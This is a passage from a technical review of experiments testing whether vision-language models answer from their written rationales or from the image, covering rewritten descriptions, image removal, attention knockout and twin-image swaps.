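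As an alternative, they built CapImagine, a model that writes what a zoom or a highlight would show instead of producing a new image. They started from Monet's training data, which includes helper images in its reasoning, and used Qwen3-VL-4B to replace each one with text. If the helper image was a crop, the text described that region, and if it had highlights or added lines, the text described what they revealed. The researchers then filtered the data and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on it.

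To test whether CapImagine's answers depend on these descriptions, the researchers had it answer each question and then removed the answer. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, rewrote the descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then continued from the altered reasoning and answered again.

| Model and condition | V\*-Bench | HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, unchanged | 82.7% | 71.1% |
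| Monet, identical latent tokens | 83.3% | 70.1% |
| CapImagine, unchanged | 85.9% | 74.1% |
| CapImagine, rewritten descriptions | 22.5% | 24.0% |

Li and colleagues report that CapImagine lost 63 points on one benchmark and 50 on the other when its text was rewritten, ending up below random guessing. Without useful text, the model could still have guessed or relied on the image, so the rewritten text must have led it to wrong answers.

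Li and colleagues call this a causal mediation analysis, but they don't report natural direct or indirect effects. Qwen3-32B rewrote the descriptions to mislead, not to match what CapImagine would have written for another image, so the drop shows how far false text can move the answer.

Like the comparison between false sentences and misplaced crops, the comparison with Monet is uneven, because identical vectors remove information while the rewritten text adds a contradiction. A fairer comparison is with another of the researchers' training runs, which replaced each description in CapImagine's training data with a single placeholder token. That version scored 82.7% on V\*-Bench and 74.1% on HR-Bench 4K, so learning to write descriptions added about three points on the first benchmark and nothing on the second. The placeholder version is a separate model and may have learned to rely more on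 the image, but its scores show that a similarly trained model can do nearly as well without the descriptions.

Latent tokens may matter little because they repeat what the model can already see. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models that use latent tokens, including Monet, on two benchmarks. In every case, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of normal. They also trained a model on images with the relevant region hidden, while the latent tokens still encoded that region. This model scored 75% with the correct tokens and about 60% with uninformative ones. A version trained on the full images scored about 79% with either kind of token.

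So a model can learn to use latent tokens when they hold something the image doesn't. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) also reports a newer model, ReaLVR, whose answers depend more on its latent tokens. A description of something plainly visible could likewise be redundant, since the image already shows it, even in a model that follows false descriptions.

### A rewrite that plants the answer

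CapImagine may have copied an answer supplied by the rewrite rather than followed a false description of the image. Li and colleagues removed the model's own answer first, but Qwen3-32B's task was to make the reasoning lead to a wrong conclusion, and it could have done so by writing that conclusion into the text.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much this can matter in text-only models. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to arithmetic problems and independently varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether the final line stated the correct answer.

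| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The final line mattered far more than the reasoning. Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 5 points when the final line was correct but by 38 points when it was wrong, so the two again interacted strongly. In a related test, corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when that part stated the answer, and by 4 points after Garcia removed the answer from it.

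Larger models were less easily misled. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer 100% of the time, Mistral-7B 98%, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. CapImagine is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen 2.5 family, so there is a serious possibility that it copies answers from the text rather than reasoning from it. Li and colleagues report only CapImagine's accuracy, not how often it chose the particular wrong answer that the rewrite supported. Even that figure wouldn't show whether it was copying, because a model that reasons from a false description would choose the same answer.

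Deleting the concluding sentence often leaves the answer in the description, because many V\*-Bench questions ask about a single property, such as the colour of an object. If the question is "What colour is the glove?", a description of a blue glove already contains the answer "blue". Any edit that changes the glove's colour in the description therefore also plants a new answer.

On either reading, CapImagine's answer depends on the text. It remains uncertain whether the model treats the text as evidence about the image and reasons from it. A better test would alter a fact several steps away from the answer, as in the television question from Lanham and colleagues' study, where the model calculated a percentage that the edit hadn't supplied. In an equivalent test for a VLM, the experimenter could show a menu and ask for the total price of soup and bread. If the soup costs 5 euros and the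 bread 2, the experimenter could change the soup's price in the description to 6 euros and delete everything after the two prices. An answer of 8 euros would show that the model had added up the prices in its description, because that total appears in neither the text nor the image.

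## Blocking the image once the facts are written down

Researchers can leave the model's own text unchanged and remove the image partway through the reply, which avoids the conflict that a planted description creates. They then test whether the remaining context is enough for the model to answer.

### Finishing a rationale without the image

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, ran an early test of this kind on QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The model first wrote a full rationale with the image in view. The researchers then divided the rationale into eight equal parts, kept the first few, removed the image and had the model write the rest again. They took the questions from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and dropped the 30.9% that the model could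 answer from the question's text alone.

Accuracy was 43.1% when the image stayed throughout and 40.9% when it was removed at the midpoint. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The researchers describe the loss as shrinking in proportion to e^(−k), where k is the number of eighths kept. This formula is only a rough fit, since it would shrink a 20-point loss to a point or less by the midpoint, where the measured loss was 2.2 points.

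Sun and colleagues call this "visual forgetting", and they also found that the model paid less attention to the image as the rationale grew. They regard this as a defect, because a model that continues from its own text will carry its mistakes forward instead of checking them against the image. But a model that had already written down everything it needed from the image would produce the same numbers. Some answers may also have settled before the midpoint, as in the work on answer inertia.

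There is some evidence that models do neglect the image while reasoning. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) put the image back into the context at four points along the rationale. This raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, averaged across three reasoning models and several benchmarks, so the rationales probably left out a little useful visual information.

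The midpoint of a rationale can come after a few dozen tokens or a few thousand, so other researchers removed the image after a fixed number of tokens. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, deleted the image's entries from the key-value cache, the store of vectors that later positions read through attention. After about 200 tokens, the deletion had almost no effect on accuracy. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, repeated the test on eight models. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-32B on mathematics (WeMath), logic puzzles (LogicVista) and questions designed to provoke hallucinations (HallusionBench):

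| Image removed after | WeMath | LogicVista | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 67.6% | 27.9% | 74.2% |
| 100 tokens | 70.3% | 35.5% | 75.5% |
| 200 tokens | 73.6% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| 300 tokens | 73.9% | 47.5% | 75.6% |
| Never | 74.3% | 51.6% | 75.7% |

On LogicVista, the model still lost four points when the image was removed after 300 tokens, so 200 tokens is not a general threshold. The later HallusionBench figures are less informative because many replies had probably ended by token 200, before the image was removed. The result at 100 tokens is better evidence, because the removal happened during far more replies and accuracy still hardly changed.

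Sammani and colleagues also gave the question and the rationale to a language model that could not see the image. On most benchmarks, its accuracy closely followed that of the VLM that had written the rationale. The rationale therefore usually contained enough information to reach the VLM's answer, although the language model could have copied a conclusion stated there.

The two ways of removing the image differ in what the model keeps. Sun and colleagues cleared the cache and gave the words back as a prompt, so the model had to process them again without the image. The cache deletions left the internal states at the words in place. The model had computed those states with access to the image, so they may hold visual information that the words don't express.

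### Attention knockout

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's need for the image depends on what the text already says. Its main tool is attention knockout, which stops chosen text positions from attending to the image tokens.

Attention gives each earlier position i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

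Knockout sets the attention scores of the image tokens to −∞, so their weights become zero and the weights of the other positions grow to keep the total at 1. From that point on, the model cannot attend to the image tokens, but it can still use any image information in the states already computed at earlier positions.

Knockout loss = accuracy without the knockout − accuracy with the knockout

The researchers could block the image from the words of the question, from the words of the answer, or from both. When they blocked it from the question, they also blocked it there in the baseline, so the knockout loss measures only the added effect of the later block.

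Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B and simple drawings of coloured shapes. In one task, the model counts the objects of a given colour in a scene of six or seven. The other task is a short dialogue. The researchers first ask which quarter of the picture contains, say, the only red triangle, and supply the correct reply, "lower_right". They then ask how many blue objects that quarter contains. It holds three objects, including the triangle, so the answer is 0, 1 or 2. The supplied reply doesn't give the colours of the other two objects.

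When the model answered directly, blocking the image from the question reduced accuracy, but blocking it from the answer positions caused no observed loss. The model had apparently already extracted the relevant image information while processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the image during the reply reduced accuracy. On the counting task, blocking the image after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as blocking it from the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused little loss.

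The same contrast appeared in TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs, even though the model was no more accurate there when it reasoned than when it answered directly. Knockout then lowered its accuracy with reasoning below that of direct answers. To check whether the instruction to reason caused this loss, the researchers kept the instruction but started the reply with "Answer:". The loss disappeared, so it came from generating the longer reply. This doesn't show that the reasoning itself was the cause, because the replies also differed in length and amount of computation.

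### Descriptions with and without the needed facts

Osaka and colleagues next supplied descriptions of the scene along with the question:

- A complete description listed every object with its colour, shape and location.
- A partial description gave the same list but withheld the colours.
- An unrelated description had the same number of tokens as the complete one but concerned something else.

On the counting task, the complete description removed the knockout loss at every point tested. With the partial or unrelated text, the loss was at least as large as with no description for knockouts up to token 64. The complete description never stated the count, so the model had to work it out from the list.

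In the dialogue task, the complete description again removed the loss. The other two changed its size but did not reliably remove it. With the partial description, the loss at early cut points was larger than with no description, but it had vanished by token 64.

The researchers also tried photographs from GQA, with questions such as what colour a skier's rope is. Blocking the image during the reply made the answers worse only when they had also blocked it from the question. The complete description removed that loss, but the other two descriptions did not. But the complete description included the colour of the rope, so the model could have copied the answer.

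The experimenters wrote all of these descriptions. In a further comparison, they put the facts in an earlier reply presented as the model's own. One version listed the quarter's contents as "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square". Another had the same length and structure but replaced each colour with the word "visible". When the reply included the colours, the knockout loss stayed near zero, even when the question could not attend to the image. Blocking the image lowered accuracy when the colours were missing.

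InternVL3-14B showed the same pattern for the single counting question and for the earlier replies, but in the dialogue task the different descriptions had much the same effect on it.

### Before and after the model writes the colours

A fixed cut point doesn't work well for text that the model wrote freely, because one reply may have named the colours by token 40 and another not until token 90. Osaka and colleagues therefore gave each reply in the dialogue task its own two cut points. The first came just before the model named the colour of either of the two objects that the first question hadn't asked about. The second came once the text gave both colours, or listed the objects in a way that implied the right count. A program found these points by comparing the text with the true colours.

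| Knockout loss | Before the colours | After the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Question could attend to the image | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Question could not | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

The difference remained when the researchers compared only images whose replies reached both points. A loss of zero across 85 replies doesn't rule out a small effect, and the total can stay the same if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Even if no answer changed, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change would be about 4%.

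Knockout could reduce accuracy just by disturbing the model. To test this, the researchers left the image accessible but recoloured objects in the relevant quarter so that the correct count changed. They ran the model on the new picture and copied the stored states at its image positions into the original run. Unlike in the twin-image test, the states at the text positions still came from the original picture.

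Suppose the right count is 1 and the new picture contains two blue objects. If the model reads the count from the stored image, the swap should make it answer "2" more often. Before the colours appeared in the text, the swaps moved answers towards the new count, but afterwards there was no observed increase in answers matching it. Putting back the states of the same picture changed nothing, and recolouring an object in a different quarter had no clear effect on accuracy. A general disturbance would not explain this pattern, since it would not favour the new count.

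The results are what we'd expect if the model wrote down the colours and then counted from its own words. But by the second cut point, the model has also written more text, has built up more internal states and may have settled on an answer. It also has less left to write, so there are fewer chances for the knockout to disrupt the reply. Osaka and colleagues therefore don't attribute the change to the act of writing. They ran these before-and-after tests only on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and only with synthetic scenes. They also used replies about the same images to develop the rule for finding the cut points, and no independent annotator has checked the rule.

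### The same words with different internal states

If the written text were all that mattered, two runs with identical text should be equally able to continue without the image. Osaka and colleagues tested this by saving the first 64 tokens of a reply and replaying them with the question either able to attend to the image or blocked from doing so. The 64 tokens could attend to the image in both conditions. The model recomputed its internal states each time, and the knockout began at token 65.

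| Where the 64 tokens came from | Question's access in the replay | Accuracy without knockout | Accuracy with knockout | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with access | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Run with access | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Run without access | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Run without access | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

The first two rows have the same 64 tokens in the reply. Blocking the question from the image lowered accuracy from 87% to 80%, even when the rest of the reply could use the image. It also raised the loss caused by the later knockout from 6 points to 14. This 8-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 15, so its size is quite uncertain, but it is hard to explain from the visible text.

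The question's positions probably held information that helped the model continue. The 64 token positions can attend to the question, so their states may have differed too. The experiment can't show which of these states mattered, and the model could write different text after token 64. But the experiment does show that a reader who sees only the first 64 tokens can't tell how much the model still depends on the image.

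The other two rows repeat the comparison with text from runs in which the question had no access. The difference in loss is larger, at 20 points, but it involves an accuracy of 33%, about what the model would get by always giving the same count. In most of these errors, the model stated that the quarter contained only the object from the first question, so the large loss reflects a recurring mistake more than a gradual shortage of information.

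How well the model could continue depended on both the content of the first 64 tokens and the question's earlier access to the image. In runs where the question had access, some replies already contained the needed colours by token 64, and these led to 42 correct answers both with and without the knockout. Among replies with no useful information about the colours, the knockout reduced correct answers from 27 to 23. In runs where the question had no access, no reply contained enough colours by token 64, and correct answers among the uninformative replies fell from 62 to 29 with the knockout.

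The effect of the question's access is less consistent in InternVL3-14B, where blocking the question increased the loss from a knockout at the start of the reply but not from later knockouts. Osaka and colleagues have not established the replay result for that model.

### Different routes for different tasks

The amount of visual information in the question's words may depend on what the question asks. Salazar and colleagues found a difference between judging relative positions and naming a shape with synthetic shapes, and a similar difference appeared with photographs. The answer followed the copied states at the question's words in 91% of cases for spatial relations, but in only 3% for naming an object.

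In a third task, the model had to say where in the picture a single object was. It relied on the image tokens for synthetic scenes, but for photographs its answer followed the question's words in 90% of cases. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the object among others in a photograph. When the prompt listed possible answers, the states at the question's words also began to influence object naming.

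These were one-word answers with no written description, so we don't know whether the same division holds once a model has described the scene. The rerouting described earlier also makes a knockout loss of zero hard to interpret. For example, blocking the final position's access to the image had no effect on naming synthetic shapes, although the model normally used that route.

The states at the question's words contained enough information to substitute for the image in most cases. When the researchers gave the model an image of random noise but inserted the question states from a run on the real photograph, it still named the object correctly 82% of the time. Similarly, a model that gives the right count after a late knockout may be using its written description, the states computed for that text, or the states at the question. Without the knockout, it may still use the image.

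### Facts the model stated and facts it only saw

A longer conversation offers another way to separate the written text from what the model saw. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose two facts in each picture and wrote replies of equal length that stated one and left out the other. They then asked about each fact, with the image either available or blocked. They also varied whether the model could see the image while it processed the earlier reply. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

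The margin is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and for a wrong alternative. Invented words controlled for the effect of simply mentioning something. In the main test on 80 images, blocking the image lowered the margin by 1.78. Without the image, stating the fact in the earlier reply raised the margin by 3.87. Stating the fact also reduced the benefit of having the image by 2.22, and the benefit fell for 79 of the 80 images.

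Once the image was blocked, the model could not reliably use facts it had seen but not stated, even though it had processed the earlier reply with the image in view. Idefics3-8B, a model from a different family, showed the same pattern.

This may seem to conflict with the replay experiment, where earlier access to the image helped even when the text was the same. The timing of the question may explain the difference. In the replay, the model could still access the image while processing the question about the colours, so it could take up the relevant information. In the dialogue test, the question came after the model had lost access to the image, and nothing earlier had indicated that it would need the unstated fact.

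Chen and colleagues also let the model write its own description of each picture, which makes the test more like ordinary use. The model could still use the facts it had mentioned without the image, and, as before, mentioning them made the image less useful later. The comparison with facts it left out is weaker here because the model chose what to mention and may have chosen what was easiest to see.

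Their results also bear on the decline in attention that led to the term "visual forgetting". Across 200 dialogues, they compared the model's attention to each region of the image during the first question with how much worse its later answers were when that region was missing. The rank correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. Low attention to a region at one moment was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would need it later.

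Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, measured the practical effect of losing image entries in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using a method that saves memory by deleting cache entries as the reasoning grows. Compared with keeping every entry, accuracy on simple questions about a chart fell by 8.3 points when they were asked first and by 24.3 points when they were asked after a round of reasoning about the same chart. By then, the method had deleted 97.9% of the image's entries. Protecting a small number of those entries recovered 17.7 of the 24.3 points with the same reasoning text.

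## Rewriting spatial claims and swapping the image behind them

Removing the image shows whether a model can finish answering from its own text, but not whether it would still use the image if it were available. Zhang tested the latter on open VLMs by keeping an image in the context and changing either a claim in the rationale or what the image shows. Each question has two options and is about a spatial relation, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera.

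### Scenes with two overlapping shapes

The most controlled questions use computer-drawn scenes in which one shape partly covers another. A typical question is whether the hexagon is in front of the circle. The overlap gives the answer, because the front shape's outline continues where the other's stops. But a model could also guess from the shapes' size or their height in the picture, so Zhang drew three sets of scenes:

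- Synthetic Depth has 500 scenes in which the front shape is always drawn larger. Picking the shape with the larger visible area gives the right answer in 98.6% of them, so a right answer doesn't show that the model used the overlap. Most analyses keep only the 431 scenes with a visible overlap.
- The occlusion twins are 200 scenes in which the front shape is never drawn larger, each paired with a twin image that swaps which shape is in front. Each image comes with an "in front of" question and a "behind" question, which makes 800 questions.
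- The balanced set has 1,600 questions about 400 scenes and their twins. Guessing from drawn size or from height is right exactly half the time.

Most of the tests used seven instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. When answering directly on the balanced set, four chose the lower shape as the closer one 85% to 96% of the time. Only Molmo-7B-D (88.2% accurate) and Qwen3-VL-8B (78.9%) clearly relied on the overlap.

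Zhang got direct answers by placing the stub "Answer: (" right after the question. To get answers after reasoning, Zhang placed the same stub after a rationale that began "Let's think step by step." The rationales were short, averaging 51 to 218 tokens depending on the model.

### Content rather than length

On a pool of 2,850 questions about drawn scenes and photographs, reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. The eight were the seven main models and the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. InternVL3.5-8B gained 2.5 points. Much of the loss came from Synthetic Depth. Without it, reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of three models and raised that of one.

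Extra length doesn't explain the losses, since neutral filler of the same length left all eight models close to their direct accuracy once the turn had ended. Lost access to the image doesn't explain them either, since showing it again after the rationale recovered at most 0.8 points. Repeating the question also recovered at most 0.8 points, and doing both recovered at most 1.5. The remaining explanation is the content of the rationale. But a model that stops using the image once it has text to follow might not use a second copy either, so showing the image again can't rule out every kind of neglect.

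### The sentence where the answer turns

Zhang also inserted the stub after each sentence of the rationale, as in early answering. The most useful cases are questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but wrongly after reasoning. In these cases, the correct option's probability still averaged 0.73 two to three sentences before it fell below 0.5 and stayed there.

The "commit sentence" is the sentence at which it falls and does not recover. The definition doesn't specify what the sentence is about, but in the seven main models, 69% to 89% of commit sentences stated a spatial relation. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, then checked samples of sentences against the image. On Synthetic Depth, 88.0% of the commit sentences they could judge contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from rationales that reached the correct answer.

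In 58% of 120 such rationales from Qwen3-VL-8B on the balanced set, a sentence before the commit sentence already contradicted the image. That earlier sentence changed the correct option's probability by less than half a percentage point on average, while the commit sentence lowered it by about 91 points. Earlier false sentences usually described the overlap, and commit sentences more often used words such as "in front" or "behind". This difference in wording can't fully explain the gap, because 37 earlier false claims that did use such words left the probability at 0.98.

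When the models wrote false claims, their internal states still contained information from the image about the true depth order. Zhang trained a simple classifier to recover that order from a model's states at the word that names the relation. It was 88% to 93% accurate in three models, and 69% to 78% accurate when a plain grey picture replaced the image. But pushing Qwen3-VL-8B's states in the direction the classifier had found didn't improve the model's accuracy on a mixed set of questions, so the model may not have been able to use this information.

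### Editing the first claim

Zhang tested whether a written claim affects the answer by editing the first sentence in the model's rationale that said which shape was in front. A true version followed a template such as "The hexagon is in front of the circle, covering part of it." A neutral version was "Let me look at the two shapes in the image carefully." The model then regenerated the rest of its rationale and answered. Zhang ran this test on six of the seven main models, using questions from Synthetic Depth and the "in front of" half of the occlusion twins.

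| Model | Direct answer | First claim unchanged | Neutral sentence | True claim | True claim minus direct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4% | 54.3% | 57.9% | 85.3% | +15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 67.2% | 65.7% | 95.2% | +27.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 97.0% | +19.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 100.0% | +34.9 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 79.0% | −12.3 |
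| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1% | 68.4% | 70.4% | 98.4% | +14.3 |

Five of the six models were much more accurate with a true claim than when they answered directly. The experimenter has to know the right answer to write the claim, so this isn't a practical remedy. But it shows that the text had a large effect on the answers even though the image was in place throughout.

Replacing the claim with the neutral sentence barely helped. Accuracy stayed within 3.5 points of ordinary reasoning because the models went on to make new false claims about as often as before. In a further test on Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang took 70 rationales that had ended in a wrong answer, replaced the earliest false relation in each with the neutral sentence, and discarded everything after it. The remaining text contained no false relation, yet the model still answered only 14.3% of the questions correctly. An experimenter who looked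 only at the effect of removing the claim might conclude that it hadn't mattered, when the model had written another like it.

False first claims also misled a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B. On the balanced set, its accuracy was 96.4% when it answered directly, 99.2% after a true first claim, and 17.6% after a false one. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell to 7.5% after a false claim. The larger model more often corrected the planted claim, writing "Wait, no" before continuing.

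On questions where reasoning had changed a right answer to a wrong one, correcting the first claim gave at most 16.5% accuracy when the later text stayed in place. When Qwen3-VL-8B could rewrite the later text, the same correction gave 96.5% accuracy on Synthetic Depth and 100% on the twins. The later text in the stored rationales still contained false claims and a wrong conclusion, which outweighed the corrected claim.

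The true claim nearly supplies the answer, as do the rewritten descriptions in the CapImagine experiment, so these edits are weak evidence that the model reasons from its text.

### The same text with a twin image

The twin swap is the opposite test. It keeps the model's own rationale fixed, with the conclusion removed, and changes only the image. Zhang's standard rule for removing the conclusion finds the last phrase that states an answer, such as "the answer is (A)", and cuts everything from the start of that sentence onward. If the new ending also states an answer, the rule repeats the cut, up to four times.

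The image effect here is how much the share of answers that are correct for the original image drops when the twin replaces it. A score of 100 means the answer always changes with the image, and zero means it never does. The photographs in the table are 151 pictures with left-or-right questions, and their twins are mirror images.

| Model | Twins, direct | Twins, text fixed | Photographs, direct | Photographs, text fixed |
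|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 | 82.8 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 | 55.6 | 1.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 10.6 |

On the twins, the fixed text reduced the image effect to between 2.0 and 8.9 points. This drop is most informative for Molmo-7B-D and Qwen3-VL-8B, whose direct answers followed the overlap. For the other models, the better evidence comes from the photographs, because mirroring the picture changed every model's direct answers a lot. On the photographs, the average image effect fell from 69.6 points to 3.4 with the fixed text.

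A third test used more natural-looking objects. Zhang pasted pairs of objects cut from photographs onto real backgrounds so that one partly covered the other, then swapped which one was on top. The image effect, measured here in answer probabilities, averaged 20.5 points for direct answers and 3.0 points when the text was held fixed.

The twins also allow a rough estimate of how much of the image's influence passes through the text. Since a scene and its twin have opposite answers, the image's total effect in percentage points is twice the accuracy minus 100. Qwen3-VL-8B was 79.1% accurate when it wrote a rationale for each image, so the total effect was about 58 points. The direct effect, with the text fixed, was 8.4 points. Each image also serves as its partner's twin, so the interaction between image and text cancels out on average. That leaves an indirect effect of about 50 points, which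 is most of the image's influence on the answer for this model and these scenes. This is only an estimate, because the model had its full rationale for the total effect and a shortened one for the direct effect.

Zhang also swapped in the twin partway through a rationale. In rationales that ended correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B's image effect fell from 47.1 points to 26.9 after the first true relation, and to 7.8 two sentences later. So the model's use of the image declined over several sentences rather than stopping as soon as it wrote a relation. In rationales that had turned a right answer wrong, the effect fell from 64.6 points just before the commit sentence to 3.7 just after. That drop is harder to interpret, because Zhang chose these cases on the basis that the correct option had become unlikely by then, which left little room for the twin to lower its probability further.

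### Conclusions left in the text

The standard rule can miss a conclusion that doesn't name an option, such as "so the circle must be behind". Zhang repeated the twin test with two stricter rules. The first removes answer headings and every closing sentence that begins with a word such as "therefore". The second also removes final sentences that introduce a conclusion partway through with a phrase such as "which means".

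| Model | Direct | Standard rule | Stricter rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 24.2 |

Qwen3-VL-32B's result changed the most. Under the standard rule, its answers seemed not to depend on the image at all, but under the strictest rule, its image effect was about a quarter of its direct effect. Part of the original result must therefore have come from leftover conclusions. The strictest rule may also overstate how much the image matters once a relation is in the text, because some rationales state their only spatial relation in the conclusion, and removing it leaves no spatial relation in the text. In the other models, the image effect rose by at most about 7 points and stayed far below the direct effect wherever the direct answers had depended on the image.

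How a model treats conclusions also affects the test. Zhang ended shortened rationales with a new sentence stating either the right or the wrong option. Molmo-7B-D, Phi-3.5-Vision, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly copied whichever option that sentence stated.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the two InternVL models often rejected a wrong conclusion, but they mainly checked whether it matched the rationale. After a rationale that had misled them, they accepted wrong conclusions more readily than right ones. The image also had some influence. On left-or-right questions, InternVL3-8B followed right conclusions 87 points more often than wrong ones, but only 37 points more often when it couldn't attend to the image. This may be why the mirrored photographs had more effect on the InternVL models when their full rationales stayed in place, about 20 points in each. They seem to use the image much more to check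 a stated conclusion than to check the description that led to it.

### Blocking the image or the sentence

Zhang ran an attention knockout on the shortened rationales, using 800 questions for each of the seven main models. Blocking the image from all the text after it changed 26.6% to 53.9% of direct answers, but only 2.1% to 9.0% of answers when the model's rationale was in the context, so the words alone were usually enough to reproduce the answer. This block is broader than a knockout partway through a reply because it also keeps image information out of the question and the rationale.

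A second knockout stopped the answer stub from attending to the text from the last written relation onwards. This changed 10% to 24% of answers, between 1.9 and 11 times as many as blocking the image. It probably understates the relation's importance, because the relation often appears in earlier sentences too. The comparison isn't exact, since the image block applies to all the text after the image and the relation block applies only to the stub. But the results of both knockouts agree with those of the twin swaps.

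### Should a model follow its own text?

Zhang accepts the objection that a coherent reasoner should answer in line with its own reasoning, so he doesn't treat agreement between answer and text as a sign of failure. Zhang tests whether the image still affects the answer once the model has written a spatial relation.

That doesn't fully answer the objection. In ordinary use, the image doesn't change partway through a response, so a model might reasonably rely on its finished description without using the image again. A small effect from swapping the image would then reflect an efficient process in which the model first describes the image and then answers from the description.

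The models' own false claims are better evidence of a problem, because the original image already contradicts them without a swap. On the 151 photographs, the seven models wrote 125 false relations and corrected none of them when they answered. Some of those photographs may have been hard to read. But across the three sets of drawn scenes, the seven models lost 3,014 answers that they had got right without the text, and 57% of these losses ended in a false written relation. Coherence doesn't require a model to ignore the image, since some closed models in the same study followed the swapped image despite their own text.

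Following its own written text helps a model when that text is more accurate than its direct answers. On the balanced set, InternVL3-8B's written relations were right 76.9% of the time and its direct answers 64.5%, so following the text improved its accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B's written relations were right 90.6% of the time, but its direct answers were right 96.3% of the time, so following the text made it less accurate. Two reasoning-trained open models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, followed even false written relations at least 94% of the time on this set. They still gained 5.7 and 8.2 points from reasoning, because their written relations were usually more accurate than their direct answers.

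### True descriptions, wrong answers

In another 24% of the lost answers, the model stated a true relation but drew the wrong conclusion from it, usually on a converse question, which asks about the same relation from the other shape's side. For example, if the model writes "The hexagon is in front of the circle" and the question is "Is the circle behind the hexagon?", it has to reverse the relation to reach the correct answer, yes. After stating a true relation, the seven models drew the wrong conclusion on 29.5% of converse questions, but on only 2.4% of questions that restated the relation in the same terms.

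Molmo-7B-D had the most trouble with this step, which accounted for 61% of its losses. Zhang took questions that it had got wrong after reasoning and replaced the commit sentence with a true one. After a sentence such as "The hexagon is in front of the circle", its accuracy depended on the question:

| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hexagon in front of the circle? | Yes | 99.0% |
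| Is the hexagon behind the circle? | No | 96.3% |
| Is the circle in front of the hexagon? | No | 50.9% |
| Is the circle behind the hexagon? | Yes | 17.1% |

All four questions ask about the same fact. Molmo-7B-D could use the sentence when the question had the same subject as the sentence, but often failed when the subject changed. The percentages cover only questions it had already got wrong, so they don't apply to its answers in general. They do help explain why the model was less accurate after a true first claim than when it answered directly. The planted claims all used "in front of", and some questions asked about the shape at the back.

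Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive to wording in a different way. On questions that reasoning had led it to get wrong, inserting the true sentence "The hexagon is in front of the circle" led to 96.4% accuracy, while the equally true "The circle has the hexagon in front of it" led to only 33.6%. After this wording and three other unusual ones, the model's next claim named the wrong shape as the front one in 37% to 71% of cases. The model was going back to its own false description more than misreading the inserted sentence. Testing only one phrasing of an edit may therefore give a poor estimate of how strongly a model depends on the content of its text.

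### When writing helps and when it hurts

These errors suggest a way to account for the overall effect of reasoning. Writing helps if the written relation is more accurate than a direct answer, and it hurts if the model then draws the wrong conclusion from a true relation. For questions where the rationale states a relation:

Change in accuracy = (W − D) + A

A = (1 − f) × (1 − W) − (1 − t) × W

W is the share of written relations that are true, and D is the accuracy of direct answers to the same questions. Answers agree with the relation at rate t when it is true and at rate f when it is false. A is the effect of the answer step. Because each question has only two options, A adds the answers that contradict a false relation, which are right, and subtracts those that contradict a true one, which are wrong.

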